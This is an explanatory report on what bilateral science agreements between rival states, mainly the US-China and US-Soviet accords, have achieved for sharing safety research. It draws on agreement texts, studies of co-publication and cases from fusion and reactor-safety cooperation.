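# What bilateral science agreements achieve for sharing safety research between rival states

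## What is a bilateral science agreement, and what does it commit a state to?

A bilateral science agreement is a written agreement between two governments that sets the terms on which their agencies, laboratories and scientists may work together. It covers practical matters such as who pays, who owns inventions, who may publish, and how people and equipment cross the border. The Congressional Research Service, in *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024), counted 60 general science agreements between the United States and foreign partners, with more than 2,000 sub-agreements under them. Most of the partners it lists are allies, such as Japan, South Korea and the European Union. A few agreements are between rival states, meaning states that treat each other as military or strategic competitors. The United States had such agreements with the Soviet Union and has one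 with China.

Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the US-China science agreement on 31 January 1979, weeks after their governments opened diplomatic relations. The United States wanted a counterweight to the Soviet Union, and China was far behind in most sciences. Neither condition holds today, but a narrower version of the agreement is still in force, and its text is a good example of what such agreements contain.

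### The parts of an agreement

The *U.S.-China Agreement on Scientific and Technological Exchange, Jan. 31, 1979*, which the USC US-China Institute publishes in full, has eleven short articles. It is an umbrella agreement, which sets rules for cooperation but does not require any particular project. Article 2 covers agriculture, energy, space, health, environment, earth sciences and engineering, and allows other fields to be added. Article 3 lists forms of cooperation, from exchanges of scholars and documents to joint research, development and testing.

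Projects are set up through implementing protocols, which are agreements between two agencies, made under the umbrella agreement, that name the field, the work and who pays. The Congressional Research Service estimated that about 30 agency protocols and 40 sub-agreements accompany the US-China text, in fields that include nuclear fusion and safety, biomedical research, and standards and metrology (the science of measurement). Outsiders know much less about these documents than about the umbrella agreement. Congress once required three departments and the CIA to report every two years on how the agreement benefited China's economy and military, but it repealed that requirement in 2016. One option the Service gave Congress in 2024 was to require the State Department to hand over all the sub-agreements.

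A joint commission plans and monitors the agreement's work. Under Article 10, each government names a co-chair and members, and the commission "shall ordinarily meet once a year", alternating between the two countries. In practice, the heads of the White House science office and China's science ministry have typically met every two years, and a smaller secretariat has met in between.

Intellectual property has caused the most trouble. Article 5 left it to the individual protocols, and the two governments later added common rules. China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), a post on a blog about Chinese patent law, describes the conflict that followed. The agreement called for a fair division of joint inventions, but Chinese regulations on technology imports gave any improvement to the party that made it, which for work done in China meant the Chinese side.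 The regulations came from the State Council, China's cabinet, and outranked the agreement, which a ministry had negotiated. A new annex in 2018 avoided the conflict by leaving ownership to negotiation and basing a researcher's rights on whether they were a visitor or an employee. China revised the regulations in 2019, after the United States had brought a case at the World Trade Organization.

Article 8 provides only that information from joint work "may be made available" to the world's scientists, and any protocol can withdraw that permission. The Congressional Research Service describes a stronger rule, that the parties are to make results public unless they agree otherwise. The difference matters for safety work because a result published in an open journal reaches the rival's engineers without further negotiation.

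Article 11 gives the agreement a five-year term, which the parties may extend, and provides that protocols made under it do not end when it does. But some protocols expire with the agreement because their own terms tie them to it. The agreement expired on 26 October 2017, and the two governments revived it three months later with a protocol reproduced in the State Department's *Scientific and Technological Cooperation* (2018). They extended it for six months, backdated to the day after it expired, and gave the same extension to every protocol whose term was tied to the agreement's.

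### What binds and what does not

Under American law, the US-China agreement is an executive agreement, which binds the government internationally without a Senate vote. It requires little. The two governments "shall" set up the commission, appoint an agency to run their side, encourage contacts "as appropriate", and use their best efforts to admit the other side's people and equipment and to give access to sites, data and materials. Almost everything else is optional, marked by "may". All of it depends on available money and each country's laws. A government could come close to meeting all these duties without sharing any safety reports.

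A memorandum of understanding commits a state to even less. It is a written statement of intended cooperation and usually has no legal force, though a few are binding despite their title. The Department of Energy's *International Commitments Primer* treats memoranda as political commitments, which may or may not be meant to lead to a formal agreement. Memoranda are also open to bodies that cannot enter legally binding international agreements, such as national laboratories.

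The "technology prosperity deals" that the United States signed with Japan and South Korea in October 2025 are a recent example. McKenzie (2025), in *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea*, reported that the two documents named AI, quantum technology and space as areas for joint work but committed no funds and were not binding. Both countries already had formal science agreements with the United States, which the deals did not replace. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments*, the State Department publishes binding agreements in an official treaty series and posts the non-binding documents it must disclose on a separate website.

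Because these duties are so soft, the main benefit of making an agreement binding is that it saves work. Agencies that want a joint project start from settled rules on ownership, entry and publication, and scientists can point to official approval when they apply for money. How much this helps in practice can be measured.

### The lapse of 2024 and the narrower text

The term that began in 2018 was due to end on 27 August 2023. By then many in Washington thought the agreement was outdated, and the Biden administration wanted new terms. To gain time, the two governments extended the agreement twice, by six months each time. The first extension, *Scientific and technical cooperation* (2023), is dated 31 August, four days after the deadline, and the second followed in February 2024. When the second extension expired on 27 August 2024, there was still no new text, and the agreement lapsed.

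The US-China agreement stayed lapsed for three and a half months. On 13 December 2024 officials in Beijing signed a protocol that amended it and extended it for five years. Xinhua's *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years* (2024) gave the starting date as 27 August, so on paper there was no gap, and the present term runs to August 2029. Republicans objected at once. John Moolenaar, who chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called the extension an attempt to tie the hands of the incoming Trump administration, as McKenzie (2024) reported in *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement*.

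The State Department said that, under the protocol, the agreement now covers only basic research and does not support work on critical and emerging technologies, including AI and quantum computing, according to ABC News' *US updates a science and technology pact with China*. Han and Razdan's *Seminal US-China science pact renewed for 5 years* added that American agencies would review current and future projects together. An official also told reporters that the agreement has an exit clause for cases of non-compliance, according to Energy Daily.

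The public could not check any of this in December because the State Department did not publish the text until April 2025. *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, highlights three changes, all of which the American side had sought.

The largest change limits the agreement to work between governments in the hard sciences. The older text had also encouraged contacts between universities and other bodies. The change was small for American officials, who had always held that the agreement governed only their own agencies' work, but Chinese officials had read it as approval of scientific contact of every kind.

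A second change concerns the safety of visiting researchers. CSIS quotes two provisions. The first, which promises best efforts on entry and access, repeats the wording of Article 7 of the 1979 text. Under the second, which is new, neither side "should" arbitrarily detain, harass or threaten people because of joint work. Drafters of international agreements generally use "shall" for duties and "should" for hopes, so this promise is weaker than it sounds.

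The third is an annex on data, which calls for openness and reciprocity and gives agencies an optional mechanism for exchanging government data. This may be the most useful addition for safety work, because China's Data Security Law of 2021 had made it harder for foreigners to work with Chinese data, and the annex at least gives agencies terms they can cite.

The State Department named AI among the technologies that the new text excludes, and the agreement no longer covers private companies, which build the leading models. An agency lawyer would probably treat even a result about how an AI system fails as excluded, because officials described the exclusion as covering whole fields, though one could argue that such a result does not "develop" the technology.

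### The agreement in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the State Department abolished the office that negotiated and oversaw American science agreements. According to FedScoop's *State Department layoffs cut science, tech offices deeper than anticipated*, roughly 17 people there lost their jobs, as did some of the colleagues who had been taking over their work, on the same day. The closure matters more for China than for most partners because the US-China agreement does not renew automatically, as McKenzie (2025) noted in *State Department Poised to Close S&T Cooperation Office*. Somebody will have to negotiate the next extension before August 2029.

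Researchers also have less money and face more restrictions. CSIS pointed to cuts in American research funding, export controls that affect almost every field, and guidance that stops recipients of National Institutes of Health grants from passing any of the money to collaborators abroad. In July 2026 the Pentagon added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities to a list of institutions that it accuses of "problematic activities". According to China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026), 88 of the 130 institutions on the list are Chinese.

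A rule on federal research grants proposed by the White House budget office could restrict cooperation more severely. It would in effect extend the existing ban on using NASA funds for bilateral work with China to every agency. According to Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), a Chinese state newspaper's account of Washington Post reporting, the rule drew nearly half a million public comments and was delayed from October to December. McLean (2026), in *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say*, still described it as a proposal in December. The rule would not breach the agreement, because the 2024 text, like the 1979 one, makes all cooperation subject to each country's laws and regulations. Either government can therefore use its own laws to prevent cooperation while still complying with the agreement.

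The cooperation that continues is mostly talk and teaching. CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, has good reason to present the relationship favourably, but its May survey, *Shifting tech landscape* (2026), names no joint project between two government agencies. Its examples are student programmes, a seminar on science education, engineering forums and unofficial dialogues among scholars. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced eight points of agreement. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents among them, but not the science agreement.

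### Why a rival would share safety work, and why it might refuse

Governments maintain bilateral science agreements partly because an accident abroad can do harm at home. Fallout drifts, infected people travel, and debris from one country's satellite can destroy another's. A state therefore has a selfish interest in how safely its rival runs reactors, handles pathogens and flies spacecraft, and sharing a useful finding with the rival may be the easiest way to serve that interest. The clearest examples are in health. CSIS credits joint influenza surveillance with improving the seasonal vaccine, which benefited Americans directly. It also argues that working with Chinese scientists lets Americans see what is happening inside Chinese science. Sceptics could reply that this gives China the same view of American science.

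The case for refusing also rests on the knowledge that is shared. In 2024 Andy Barr, a Republican congressman, called the decades of cooperation "the greatest outpouring of American scientific and technology expertise in history". The Congressional Research Service reports that in 2017 American patent officials identified more than 400 Chinese patents that came out of projects under the agreement and earned American firms nothing. Officials on both sides praised a joint clean-energy research centre, set up in 2009 with more than 1,000 participants, but American companies protested because they thought it was helping China to compete in electric vehicles.

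These examples concern products, and the centre set out to commercialise new technology. Sharing a safety finding, meaning a result about how a technology fails or causes harm, or how to prevent it, carries a different kind of risk. An engineer who knows exactly where a machine breaks can run it closer to the limit, and an adversary who knows the same thing can try to break it. A government may also keep quiet for reasons unrelated to competition, because reporting a failure means admitting it. China reportedly held back influenza strains that American vaccine makers needed, and critics cite this as evidence that it is an unreliable partner.

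### Findings, technologies and two tests

Sharing a finding differs from handing over a technology, and much of the argument over sharing with rivals concerns how clearly the two can be separated. If a valve sticks in the cold, a report of the fault and the temperature at which it appears is a safety finding. The drawings, alloy and welding practice for a valve that does not stick are a technology, and whoever receives them gains a capability, something new that they can do or build. The report also adds a little to the rival's capability, since it helps them avoid a bad design. Some of what makes the better valve work is tacit knowledge, which people learn by working side by side and cannot fully write down, so a long joint project may transfer knowledge that documents do not. Article 3 of the 1979 agreement allows both kinds of sharing without distinguishing between them.

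Two questions help in judging what an agreement has done for safety. The first is whether information exchange took place, meaning that one side received data, reports or warnings from the other. A signature, a conference or a joint statement does not count by itself.

The second is whether the two sides came to use a shared evaluation method, meaning a test or measurement that both accept and that each can run or check for itself. A state that receives its rival's accident report has to trust that it is accurate, and critics of the US-China agreement complain that Chinese partners have not been forthright with results. With a common test, the state can repeat the measurement. But agreeing on a test can require more disclosure than reporting results, because it can mean revealing how one's own equipment works. An agreement can also succeed by one of these measures and fail by the other. Two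 countries might exchange incident reports for decades while measuring danger in different ways, or agree on a common test without sharing their results.

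## How much difference does signing or ending an agreement make?

*Recent Developments in China-U.S. Cooperation in Science* (Wagner, Bornmann and Leydesdorff, 2014) reports that American and Chinese scientists published 3 joint papers in 1978, the year before their governments signed the science agreement, and 20,371 in 2012. The growth may have had causes other than the agreement. Chinese science expanded enormously over the same years, and many Chinese students went to American universities and kept their contacts when they returned home. The cause may also run the other way, with governments signing and renewing agreements because their scientists already work together.

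### Agreements and joint papers

Wagner and colleagues doubted that official agreements had done much beyond removing barriers. American science agreements rarely commit money, and an American grant-holder can often share little of a grant with a foreign partner. To test whether official support matters, the team compared China with Russia. During the 1990s the United States spent more than $300 million a year on civilian uses of Russian science and on joint work with Russian scientists, and nothing comparable on China. Russia's share of America's internationally co-authored papers fell from 3.9% in 1997 to 2.7% in 2008 and 2.4% in 2012. China's share rose from an average of 2.5% in 1986–1997 to 10.4% in 2008. Wagner and colleagues concluded that scientists had built the relationship with China themselves, because they wanted to work with each other.

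The comparison is suggestive, but it is evidence about funding rather than about signing agreements, since the United States had science agreements with both countries. Russian science was also declining, and without American money the fall might have been steeper. The agreement with China may also have worked indirectly. The Congressional Research Service describes it as the framework under which Chinese students came to the United States, and Wagner and colleagues say that ties formed during study often last. If so, some of what looks like scientists' own initiative began with a government decision to admit them as students.

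A better test would compare many pairs of countries before and after signing with pairs that never signed. Ideas on Europe's *B-STA-R* introduces a public dataset of bilateral science agreements that could support such a test, compiled by Rüffin at the WZB social science centre in Berlin. But governments do not sign at random. *China's use of formal science and technology agreements* (2023) identifies Chinese agreements with at least 52 countries. China signed the first in the 1950s with other communist states, turned to scientifically advanced countries in the late 1970s, and has lately signed dozens with poorer countries, possibly to win goodwill. A rise in joint papers after any of these agreements could come from the warmer relations that led to it. science-diplomacy.eu's *Science and Innovation Diplomacy Agencies*, a study of agreements signed by six countries and the European Union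 between 1961 and 2016, contrasts diplomats' high opinion of such agreements with how little is known about their effects.

The evidence is better for agreements that organise work on a particular technology. *International Technology Agreements for Climate Change* uses patent data from 33 OECD countries between 1970 and 2009 to examine multilateral energy agreements, each of which commits its members to joint research on one technology. Membership was associated with significantly more co-invention, meaning patents with inventors in more than one country. If the remaining countries joined, co-invention would rise by an estimated 90% or so in wind power and fuel cells. That is probably too high, because countries tend to join agreements on technologies they already care about, and most of the members were allies. Still, these agreements resemble the implementing protocols under a science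 agreement more than the umbrella text.

Small practical changes can matter too. Since 2023, China has extended visa-free entry in stages to citizens of some countries. Cai, Liu and Wang (2025) used this staging to compare countries that already had visa-free entry with countries that did not, and found that the policy significantly increased joint papers with Chinese scientists.

### Political pressure while the agreement was in force

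In 2014 Wagner and colleagues thought that political opposition, including the Wolf Amendment's limits on NASA, might have little effect on cooperation between scientists. That view was tested in August 2018, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American public research in medicine, asked universities to look into undisclosed foreign funding. In November the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage that ran until 2022. Many of its cases concerned researchers who had not disclosed Chinese affiliations or income. The two governments had revised and extended the science agreement in 2018.

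Joint work between American and Chinese scientists fell anyway. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (Wagner and Cai, 2022) found that papers with both American and Chinese authors made up 2.71% of the world's papers in 2019 and 2.36% in 2021. The pandemic cannot easily explain this, because the decline began in 2019 and China's joint work with the European Union kept growing. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, from the Australian think tank ASPI, also found that joint research in critical technologies peaked in 2019, though the United States remained China's largest partner.

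Those are national totals. Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) measured how the investigations affected individual scientists in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*. They compared 35,140 American life scientists who had written papers with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 whose foreign co-authors were all in other countries. Their difference-in-differences design compares how each group changed over the same period, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both equally. After 2018, the scientists with co-authors in China published 2.1% fewer papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical journals, relative to the other group, and their PubMed papers drew 10.1% fewer citations. The two groups had followed similar trends before the investigations, and the gap opened before the pandemic.

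The NIH cases known by July 2021 involved 214 scientists, at most about one in 160 of the group with Chinese co-authors, so most of the effect must have been on scientists who were never investigated. In interviews with Jia and colleagues, several scientists said they had become less willing to start projects with China. *Scientific Isolation* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 survey of about 1,950 researchers at leading American universities. Among the scientists who had recently done research involving China, 16% had ended or suspended a collaboration early, and most of these gave the China Initiative as a reason for distancing themselves. Another survey, *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), found that most Chinese-origin scientists in America feared investigation and that some experienced researchers were avoiding federal grants.

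American scientists with Chinese co-authors also went on to receive 17.5% less federal funding a year than similar scientists without them, and they were more likely to change research topic. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) found this in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* by matching 6,926 scientists who had Chinese co-authors with 13,685 who did not. Changing topic protected scientists' funding in some fields, but not in sensitive ones such as nanotechnology and high-energy physics.

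Studies differ on how much Chinese scientists lost. Aghion and colleagues compared Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans with others who had worked with Europeans. After 2018 the first group's citations fell by 6% and its papers in leading journals by about 9%. Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, found that the productivity of ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States fell by 8 to 11%, but found no similar fall among researchers in China. The two results may be compatible because Flynn and colleagues grouped Chinese researchers by whether they cited American work, while Aghion and colleagues grouped them by whether they wrote papers with Americans, and losing a co-author should hurt a researcher more than losing touch with American research.

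Chinese scientists did not become isolated either. Wagner and Cai (2026), in *Network Evolution and National Interests*, mapped co-authorship between countries from 2001 to 2024 using 136.6 million publications. They measured how often the United States lay on the shortest path linking two other countries, and found that this measure fell by about 80%, mostly because other countries began working together directly. An American government that ends an agreement today therefore closes one of many routes to collaboration, although American partners still account for much joint work.

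These studies suggest that an umbrella agreement cannot keep cooperation going when a government that signed it makes cooperation feel dangerous. They provide less evidence about what happens when an agreement ends. It is too early to measure the effect of the 2024 lapse, since papers can appear up to five years after the research begins.

Almost none of this evidence concerns safety research. The studies count papers, citations, grants and patents across whole fields, and none separates findings about how a technology fails from other results. An accident report that one regulator sends to another would not appear in their data. The counts also give no extra weight to joint work that prevented harm, such as a decades-long US-China study that CSIS credits with helping to prevent millions of birth defects.

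### When governments cut agreements

Governments have sometimes ended agreements outright. These cases are weak evidence of the agreements' effects, because sanctions and travel limits usually began at the same time, but they show which work continued.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed a general science agreement at their Moscow summit in May 1972. By 1974 they had eleven cooperation agreements, in fields such as health, energy, space and transport. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter left the agreements in force but cut back the meetings and exchanges held under them. In February 1980 the US National Academy of Sciences, a private body, suspended joint seminars with its Soviet counterpart to protest the exile of the physicist Andrei Sakharov, but let exchanges of individual scientists continue.

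Ronald Reagan went further after Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981. He announced that the United States would not renew agreements that were about to expire, including those on energy and on science and technology. Both lapsed in 1982, as did the agreement on space. The agreements on health, the environment, agriculture and atomic energy stayed in force, though with less activity. Which fields lost their agreement depended partly on when it was due to expire, because letting an agreement lapse was easier than breaking one that had years to run. In 1984 Reagan announced that his government would revive work on health, the environment and agriculture, where the agreements were still in force.

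The next round of cuts ran in a different order, with most contact halted before the agreement was suspended. In September 2013 the American and Russian governments signed an agreement on nuclear research that would have given each side's scientists access to the other's laboratories. Russia annexed Crimea six months later, and in April 2014 the US Department of Energy halted most visits and meetings with Russian nuclear bodies. The agreement remained formally in force until October 2016, when Russia suspended it, citing the American restrictions. In the same week Russia ended a joint study of how to convert its research reactors from highly enriched uranium, which a thief could use in a weapon, to safer fuel, even though this work reduced a danger to both sides. But the two countries kept cooperating to remove highly enriched uranium from research reactors in other countries. Neither had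 to admit the other's inspectors to its own sites for that work, and both wanted the material gone.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Commission suspended Russian bodies from its research programme within days. In June the White House told federal agencies to wind down joint research with institutions affiliated with the Russian government, though projects already under way could finish. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, let its agreement with Russia expire in November 2024. But it kept a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international body based near Moscow, so some scientists working in Russia could continue to collaborate.

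Cooperation on ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France, also continued after 2022. Russia is a full member under a treaty and was making magnets and other parts the project needed, so excluding it would have hurt the remaining members. A programme of visits and workshops lacks that protection, because either government can stop it by refusing to approve travel.

### The Clean Energy Research Center

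Unlike most science agreements, the US-China Clean Energy Research Center had money, named projects and detailed rules on inventions. According to its website, Barack Obama and Hu Jintao announced it in November 2009 as a $150 million venture. Much of that was Chinese or private money. GAO's *U.S.-China Cooperation* (2016), an audit for Congress, found that American agencies committed about $97 million to all clean-energy work with China between 2008 and 2015, two-thirds of it to three programmes, including the Center. The Center's teams worked on clean coal, clean vehicles and energy-efficient buildings.

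The designers tried to settle ownership in advance. No team could start work until its members had agreed a Technology Management Plan, which both governments endorsed. According to Berkeley Lab's *Intellectual Property*, participants in both countries had the right to a non-exclusive licence for any invention from a jointly funded project, and the plan set out how to resolve disputes. The Center also ran workshops on intellectual property and recruited volunteer experts to answer questions. One American participant told GAO that the plan had helped when a Chinese company wanted an exclusive licence and the American side wanted to be free to license others.

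By the end of 2015, the Center had run more than 80 projects and launched 15 products, including software for saving energy in buildings. One team used data from a Chinese power plant to model carbon capture at an American one, and found that capture could cost much less than first estimated. It is hard to judge whether this was a good return, because the Department of Energy tracked 19 key performance measures but set no targets for them. Its officials told GAO that nobody can know what research will achieve before it begins.

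Outside assessments were less positive. Lewis (2014), in *Managing intellectual property rights in cross-border clean energy collaboration*, found that the Center had produced new intellectual property, but that very little of it came from Americans and Chinese working together. *Gains from Collaborative R&D*, a conference paper based partly on interviews with participants, found that many projects combined contributions from both countries, but that overall productivity fell short of expectations. It attributed this partly to the difficulty of reconciling two systems of intellectual property law. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Clean Energy Cooperation* reported that some joint energy programmes had started slowly and were only then beginning to show benefits.

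American officials also told GAO that the trust the Center built had helped make possible the two presidents' joint climate announcement of November 2014. That may be true, but it is hard to check.

GAO's findings cast some doubt on the complaint by American firms that the Center neglected the risk of sharing basic technology and so helped Chinese carmakers. American participants shared technology they had developed beforehand in only 3 of the more than 80 projects, and the companies that GAO interviewed had no serious objection to the way the Department of Energy handled the risk. They kept their best technology out of the projects. Both companies from the vehicles team that discussed the matter said they would not share such technology in any joint research. The evidence is not conclusive, because GAO spoke to only a dozen participating organisations, and people who work together can pass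 on tacit knowledge without licensing anything. But it suggests that good ownership rules were not enough to persuade firms to share technology with possible competitors.

Participants did share test data freely. Some American and Chinese members of the vehicles team agreed to exchange results from battery testing, which saved months of work. These tests can take months or years because engineers must discharge a battery repeatedly to learn how it ages. Of everything the Center produced, this comes closest to an exchange of safety findings, since how a battery ages bears on how it fails. However, GAO describes the exchange as a way to save time and does not mention both sides adopting a common test.

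### What the patent counts can show

The 2017 count of more than 400 Chinese patents covers the whole science agreement, so it cannot be used to judge the Clean Energy Research Center. It does show that Chinese organisations obtained and commercialised patents from joint work, and that the agreement's promise of a fair division did not guarantee the American side a return.

The number of Chinese patents from joint projects cannot show how much the United States lost. That would require knowing how many patents Americans obtained from the same projects, what the Chinese patents were worth, and whether the Chinese inventors would have made the same advances alone. The patents are not evidence of theft either, since Chinese rules at the time gave the Chinese side the rights to such improvements.

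A larger number from 2024 is even weaker evidence. The US patent office told a House committee in a letter that inventors based in China had obtained 1,020 patents with the help of US government funding. According to Asia Financial, 356 of these involved money from the Department of Health and Human Services, the most of any agency. The letter did not identify any projects or indicate that the funding came from the science agreement, according to a Reuters report carried by Tempo, an Indonesian news magazine. The yearly number of these patents peaked at 99 in 2019 and was down to 61 in 2023.

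Better figures are unlikely soon. According to China IPR, the 2024 text does not require the two sides to tell each other about patents from joint work. Even complete patent counts would be a poor guide to safety research, because discovering that a machine fails in the cold, for example, usually yields nothing to patent.

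## What did fusion and reactor-safety agreements achieve?

The agencies that ran nuclear cooperation kept minutes, visitor figures and lists of documents. These records show what rival states gave each other in fusion and reactor safety, and are better evidence than papers and patents.

### Why fusion research became public

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. It needs a plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have separated from their atoms, and no solid wall can hold one. A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber that holds the plasma with magnetic fields. Coils around the ring produce one field, and a current through the plasma produces another. Together they make the field lines spiral around the ring, which keeps particles from drifting to the walls. Igor Tamm and Andrei Sakharov worked out the principles in 1950 while developing Soviet thermonuclear weapons, according to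 Smirnov's *Tokamak foundation in USSR/Russia 1950–1990* (2009), a history by a physicist at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow. The institute started the first tokamak in 1958.

In the same year, the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and other countries presented 105 fusion papers at a United Nations conference in Geneva. Most of the work had been secret until shortly before. The rivals turned out to have been pursuing nearly the same lines of research, apparently without any leaks. Smirnov adds that magnetic machines had no evident military use, which was true of the machines of the time. Tamm and Sakharov had calculated that a full-scale reactor could make tritium or uranium-233, both usable in weapons, but nobody was close to building one.

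Weapons-related fusion was different because a hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to compress and heat its fuel, so anyone who understands the compression is partway to understanding the bomb. Inertial confinement, a civilian approach in which lasers or particle beams crush a small pellet of fuel, raises the same problem. A 1983 Department of Energy review, among the declassified papers in the Reagan Library's *Treaties & Agreements*, still described most of that subject as classified.

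### The T-3 measurement

In August 1968, at a conference near Novosibirsk, the head of the Soviet fusion programme, Lev Artsimovich, announced that the T-3 tokamak had heated electrons to more than 10 million degrees and held the plasma for 10 to 20 thousandths of a second. Princeton's stellarator, a ring-shaped machine that twists its field with external coils, had never passed one million degrees or one thousandth of a second, according to ITER's *August 1968*. Many physicists had expected ring-shaped machines to hold heat less well as the plasma grew hotter, based on a widely used formula, but the Soviet tokamaks beat that formula's prediction tenfold.

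Western researchers doubted the Soviet team's electron temperature, which the team had calculated from the plasma's effect on the surrounding magnetic field. That effect depends on the plasma's total energy, and a small number of extremely fast electrons could carry much of that energy and make the others seem hotter than they were. Physicists already knew of these "runaway" electrons. Harry Dreicer of the Los Alamos laboratory had shown in the 1950s that electrons keep accelerating above a certain electric field, which explained the strong X-rays from Princeton's own machine, as Dreicer recalled in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Harry Dreicer Interview* (2017). At Novosibirsk, Princeton's laboratory director, Melvin Gottlieb, told Artsimovich that the Russians must have measured runaways.

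Artsimovich's group tried to answer part of the criticism with a second measurement. It had measured the temperature of the ions, the heavier particles in the plasma, at about 4.5 million degrees by catching atoms that escaped. When some physicists called that figure too high, the group counted the neutrons that fusion reactions gave off and got about 5 million degrees, as Tuck's *Artsimovich Talks About Controlled-Fusion Research* reported in June 1969. But this check relied on Soviet instruments and staff, and it did not directly test the electron temperature.

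By then Artsimovich had invited Sebastian Pease, director of the British fusion laboratory at Culham, to send a team with its own equipment to carry out a different kind of check. Culham had been using Thomson scattering on fusion plasmas for about five years. The operator fires a laser pulse of a single wavelength through the plasma, and free electrons scatter a tiny fraction of the light. Electrons moving towards the detector shorten the wavelength of the light they scatter, and those moving away lengthen it. Hotter electrons produce a wider spread of wavelengths, so the width of the spread gives the temperature. The brightness of the scattered light gives the density. Each electron scatters roughly the same amount of light, so a few runaway electrons barely affect the result.

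A British team of four scientists and a technician reached Moscow in the spring of 1969 with five tonnes of equipment. They opened up the tokamak to fit windows and aligned the laser on mounts that had to resist severe vibration from the generators below. ITER's *Science collaboration in the time of the Cold War*, which draws on a memoir by team member Mike Forrest, dates the breakthrough to 22 July. By early August the team had taken readings from about 88 plasma shots, and most of the temperatures were around 10 million degrees, according to ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer*. The Nature paper, *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (1969), reported temperatures from 100 electronvolts to 1 kiloelectronvolt, or roughly 1 to 12 million degrees, and found that the results agreed with other techniques wherever they could be compared directly.

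Princeton immediately decided to convert its stellarator into a tokamak, and the converted machine matched the T-3 results six months later. Other laboratories in the United States, France, Japan and Germany also turned to tokamaks. By 1983 the Department of Energy estimated that most of its fusion spending in the previous decade had gone to the Soviet design.

The British visit settled the dispute because it dealt with both reasons for doubt. Thomson scattering did not depend on the assumption that critics had attacked, and the British team had no stake in a Soviet success. If anything, a low reading would have suited Western laboratories better. Other laboratories could then build a tokamak and repeat the measurement, as Princeton did. Thomson scattering is still a key instrument on tokamaks, according to the UK Atomic Energy Authority's *Mission to Moscow*, so the shared evaluation method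 lasted.

The measurement required the Soviet Union to let foreigners dismantle part of a machine in the institute that had been home to its nuclear weapons programme, though the KGB apparently bugged the visitors' flat. The Soviet government could admit them because magnetic fusion was already public. The visitors were also measuring the machine's performance, which Artsimovich was eager to prove. A state has less reason to invite a rival to confirm that its technology is dangerous.

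### From the 1973 agreement to ITER

The T-3 visit began with an invitation from one laboratory head to another. Formal cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union expanded four years later, when Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed an agreement on the peaceful uses of atomic energy that covered fusion, fast breeder reactors and basic physics. The fusion part consisted mostly of visits and workshops. In 1976, the peak year, American scientists spent 191 person-weeks in the Soviet Union and Soviet scientists spent 142 in the United States. Both figures were zero in 1980 and 1981, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

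The Department of Energy argued in its 1983 review that the visits were cheap and useful. American travel cost less than $200,000 a year, and almost all detailed American knowledge of the Soviet programme came from the exchange. The department also said that Soviet scientists hardly ever discussed problems at international conferences but did so with American colleagues they had come to know, which helped the Americans avoid repeating Soviet mistakes. That comes close to an exchange of safety findings, and it depended on personal trust that took years to build. The department wanted the agreement renewed, so it had reason to stress the benefits. The White House science office doubted the scientific value and worried about technology leaks, and the intelligence agencies wanted future work confined to theory and data analysis. Reagan approved the renewal in June 1983, with instructions to review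 each exchange for sensitive technology.

Cooperation on reactor safety went badly under the 1973 agreement. The joint committee approved the safety of light-water reactors, the most common type of power reactor, as a topic in April 1978, and the two sides exchanged delegations that year. The programme was dropped after the invasion of Afghanistan, while fusion visits resumed in 1982. By then fusion scientists had a decade of contacts to draw on, whereas reactor-safety specialists had barely started working together.

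Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev revived fusion as a diplomatic project at their Geneva summit in November 1985, when they called for the widest practicable international cooperation on it. This led to ITER, a reactor meant to show that fusion power is technically feasible. The Soviet Union, the United States, the European Community and Japan began designing it together in 1988. That February, the Los Angeles Times article *A Star Is Waiting to Be Born* suggested that such a project would benefit from better US-Soviet relations and help sustain them. The United States withdrew in the late 1990s and returned in 2003, the year China joined. The seven members, which also include Russia, South Korea and India, signed the current treaty in 2006.

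ITER is still unfinished in 2026, and its current timetable puts the start of research operations in 2034. The project also has an unusual way of applying a common safety test. Its treaty places it under French nuclear safety law, so parts built in Russia, China and the United States must all satisfy one regulator. That is easier to accept because the regulator belongs to none of those three rivals, and because magnetic fusion reveals little about weapons. Governments would find it much harder to agree on a regulator for a technology they were each trying to lead.

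### DIII-D and EAST

Chinese fusion research drew on both superpowers. The Soviet Union built T-7, the first large tokamak with superconducting magnets. The machine later went to China, where the plasma physics institute in Hefei rebuilt it and then built a larger tokamak, EAST.

The best-known joint work with American scientists paired EAST with DIII-D, a tokamak that the company General Atomics runs in San Diego for the Department of Energy. DIII-D has flexible heating and many instruments, but its plasmas last only seconds, while EAST's superconducting magnets let it run for minutes. From the early 2010s, teams from both laboratories tested ways of running a plasma on DIII-D and then extended them on EAST. American staff joined some of the EAST sessions from a control room in San Diego. EAST's control software was adapted from DIII-D's, so the partnership transferred technical capability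 as well as research results.

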